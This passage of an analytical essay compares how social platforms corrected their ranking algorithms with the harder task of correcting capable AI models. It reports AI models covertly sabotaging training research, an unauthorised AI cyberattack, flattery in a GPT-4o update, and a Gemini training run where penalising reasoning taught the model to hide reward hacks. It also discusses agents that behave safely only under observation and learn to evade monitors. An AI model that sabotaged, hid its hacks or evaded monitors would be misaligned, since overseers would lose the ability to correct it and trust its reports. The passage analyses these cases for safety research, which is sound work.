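Most of the platforms' corrections were partly successful. YouTube reduced recommendations of conspiracy videos without eliminating them, and Facebook's survey terms somewhat improved users' feeds. These results favour the critics' description of the problem. Whether partial success would be enough for a much more powerful system depends on how much damage the remaining faults could do.

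*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* makes a rough estimate for one hopeful case. A very careful team begins with an AI that mostly accepts correction, and tries to improve it step by step. The essay puts the chance of doom at 25% from a jump in capability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what to aim for. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

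0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%

The chance of success depends heavily on whether the dangers are independent. It could be as high as 30% if they tended to occur in the same cases, and zero if they occurred in different ones. These figures are guesses, which the essay offers as thinking out loud. The essay disputes the claim that failure is certain, and an 11% chance of success is far from that, but neither side thinks the plan would probably work.

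Wentworth answered that fields facing hidden problems mostly make progress when something else exposes those problems. Market feedback, for instance, works when a reasonable share of customers can recognise a fault. The platform cases fit this closely, since a viewer misled by a thumbnail knows at once that the video is bad, but hardly anyone can tell from their own feed that a ranking formula is making political parties more negative.

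### Costlier mistakes and less time

In the 2019 debate, Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have much more control over a machine's objective than over another person's, but he was concerned about machines becoming more powerful. As long as agents with flawed objectives were weak, their mistakes stayed small and local. A smarter agent can more easily exploit a flaw in its objective, and each flaw does more harm, so people get less warning and have less time to respond.

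For harm that builds up steadily, the relationship is simple:

total harm = harm per day × days until the correction

Facebook took about 14 months to act on the 2019 proposal to cut the weight of angry reactions. If a system did damage ten times as fast, its owner would have to make the same correction in about six weeks to keep the total damage the same. Nothing in Facebook's handling of that proposal suggests it could have moved that quickly outside an emergency.

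The formula no longer applies if one mistake can do permanent damage. Suppose that each new version of a powerful system has an independent chance p of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in n versions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 2019, YouTube made more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of borderline content. It could keep trying because a bad change only made recommendations worse until the next one. If each of 30 changes to a more capable system carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 26%. With a 0.1% risk per change, it would be 3%. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador disagreed with Russell partly over how much risk was acceptable. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential.

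LeCun proposed building AI as powerful as the smarter agents to set their objectives. He compared it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to tell real examples from generated ones and so trains a second model to produce better fakes. Bengio replied that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that training against a fixed one doesn't work because the second model settles on a single type of output that passes. Platforms have had similar trouble with their classifiers. After YouTube began demoting conspiracy videos, recommendations of them shifted to channels that seemed to escape the demotion. Automated judges still help, but their owners have to keep retraining them.

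LeCun also said that nobody in 2019 had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, but that is no longer true. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) starts from an incident in which an AI model carried out a cyberattack that nobody had authorised. A company that discovers such an attack afterwards can correct the model but can't undo the break-in.

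Greater speed might also help people to respond. Clarke says people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. People ignore the warnings when a problem develops too slowly, but if it develops too fast, the first warning may be a disaster. Facebook's reshare problem developed slowly. Clarke is unsure where AI will fall between these extremes but leans towards thinking that faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even after deciding to act.

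### How rankers differ from more capable systems

A ranker is easier to correct than a language model. An engineer can stop a ranker from rewarding angry reactions by setting their weight in the ranking formula to zero. No single number controls flattery or dishonesty in a language model, so its developers have to retrain it with new examples or rewards and then test what else has changed.

A ranker also doesn't react to the prospect of correction. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes transcripts in which AI models covertly sabotaged laboratory research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Anthropic cautions that the models' written reasoning may not reflect why they acted. But even rare sabotage of training would matter, since training is how developers correct a model.

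The holdout, the platforms' best instrument, relies on a ranker behaving the same way whether or not analysts are comparing its results. That may not hold for a capable agent. Baum argues that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to follow safety rules only during the training. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* suggests putting the system in situations where it seems to the system that no one is watching. The essay concedes that the imitation would never be perfect but argues that good behaviour there would still be some evidence. An AI company may have millions of users to test on, as platforms do, but the precision of a large sample doesn't help if the system behaves differently during the test.

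Most of the harm from ranking also built up gradually. Each bad recommendation did little damage, so the companies could wait for results, though they often waited much longer than they needed to.

In other ways, platforms are harder to correct than chatbots or coding models. A feed's effects depend on what millions of other people post, and may be visible only in averages. A chatbot's mistake often appears in a single conversation, which the user can show to others, and developers can ask the old and new versions the same question. Facebook also had to decide how much anger is good for politics, which people dispute. There is no comparable dispute about whether a coding model should delete a test to make its program appear to pass.

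Some corrections threatened Facebook's business, because comments and sessions were valuable to it even when they came from quarrels. Whether an AI developer faces the same conflict depends on the failure. The developer has a commercial reason to fix a model that cheats at programming, since customers who find out will leave. But flattery may attract customers, so correcting it could hurt the business.

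### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

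According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the problem arose because OpenAI had trained the model too heavily on users' immediate reactions, a cause that would be familiar to anyone who worked on Facebook's feed. Users recorded these reactions with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Adding this feedback to training weakened the influence of the other reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

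An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody touches the older signals. Suppose that the existing reward models give a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' reactions give the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8. If the total reward is

older score + w × user reaction

then the frank answer wins until w passes 2. Above that, training favours flattery. The arithmetic is the same as for the two Facebook posts whose order depended on the weight of a comment.

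OpenAI also had a warning before the release. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", although the company had asked them to concentrate on tone and style and had not told them to look for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations missed the problem. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well in its short A/B tests, which were randomised experiments like those the platforms ran. These tests measured approval, and OpenAI gave the results more weight than the doubts of testers who had looked at the answers themselves. YouTube's two-week tests would have misled the platform about tabloid videos in much the same way.

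OpenAI responded faster than Facebook had. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives, along with acknowledgements from OpenAI engineers. Anyone could propose a terrible idea and post ChatGPT's enthusiastic reply, so the evidence was easy to share. The update was also easy to reverse, because OpenAI still had the previous version and few people could have come to depend on the new one in three days. Facebook would have had a harder time withdrawing its 2018 formula, because it had slowed the decline in comments.

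The withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is good evidence that an AI company can quickly reverse a conspicuous mistake. It is weaker evidence that a company can correct milder flattery. A slightly sycophantic model might please its users in every test without producing an answer ridiculous enough for them to share. Withdrawing the update returned GPT-4o to its earlier level of flattery but did not establish what that level was.

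Three days can also be enough to harm someone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the updated model endorsed harmful statements. The brief was a response to a New York Times article about people who spiralled after a chatbot answered their questions. If such cases are rare, they will barely change an average satisfaction score.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to give users more control over the model's behaviour. Social platforms had already tried both. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal flattery that people soon tire of, just as Facebook's two-year holdout revealed clickbait, but it will miss flattery they keep enjoying. Few people used the controls that platforms offered.

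### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google's case is more troubling, although it happened in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

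Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

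If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On that assumption, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. Use of the vocabulary fell much further, perhaps because the model discussed each hack in fewer or vaguer words. Someone monitoring only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

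Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the other run. It isn't clear that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, because reward training can produce that by itself.

LeCun proposed fixing unforeseen behaviour by adding new terms to the objective. This was such a term, and it taught the model to stop talking about the behaviour. The developers in Wentworth's example responded to their software manager in the same way. Nothing in the platform record is quite like this. Some creators may have learned to evade YouTube's classifier, but they were people outside the system, and the ranking formula itself didn't conceal anything.

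Even so, Google found the problem using the methods that LeCun's optimism depends on. It measured the model's solutions separately from what the model wrote, compared two runs, and cited the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy helps keep the reasoning useful as evidence but doesn't stop the shortcuts, so Google still needs a way to train them out.

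Baum gives a general reason to expect more failures like this. Imagine an agent that earns a reward for finishing a task and a penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest version, breaking the rule pays whenever

extra reward > chance of detection × penalty

If breaking a rule earns an extra reward of 1 and the penalty for being caught is 10, breaking it increases the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. A penalty of 100 lowers that threshold to 1%. But training also rewards the agent for getting better at avoiding detection, so further training can make it less safe. A better monitor helps until the agent learns to evade it. This argument about incentives doesn't show how often real training produces agents that evade detection.

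More encouragingly, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers seem able to reduce the cheating that evaluators can detect. Google's run is a reason to check such gains against evidence other than the model's own admissions.

Developers can also lack the right test. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

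### Being able to fix a failure and being willing to

LeCun's optimism mainly concerned ability, while Russell's remark about profit concerned willingness. The two can come apart in either direction.

| Failure | Could the company fix it? | Was it willing? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: extra weight on angry reactions | Yes, by changing a number | Only after more than a year of argument |
| OpenAI: flattering GPT-4o update | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | Yes, within days, amid public criticism |
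| Google: unmentioned shortcuts in a test run | Partly, since it could stop causing the silence but not all the shortcuts | Yes |

Facebook could have made its correction at any time, so its delay mainly shows how a company may act when a fix might lower a metric its managers care about. We can learn little from it about whether engineers can fix a more capable system. An AI company under pressure to gain users could similarly delay fixing a model that flatters people, and OpenAI's reliance on favourable A/B results is an early sign of that pressure.

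Google wanted to find the problem and had little reason to leave it alone, but it still lacked a method for training away shortcuts without the risk of hiding them. Even a company with no profit motive could be unable to fix failures of that kind.

Journalists, customers and regulators can press a company to fix a failure it knows about, as they did with YouTube. They can't do much about a failure that neither they nor the company can detect. Detecting those failures takes research into how models work and tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and this work has to be done before the system is powerful enough to do permanent damage. Outside pressure could make detection harder if a company responds by penalising every visible sign of a problem, since Google's run suggests that the signs may disappear while the problem remains.
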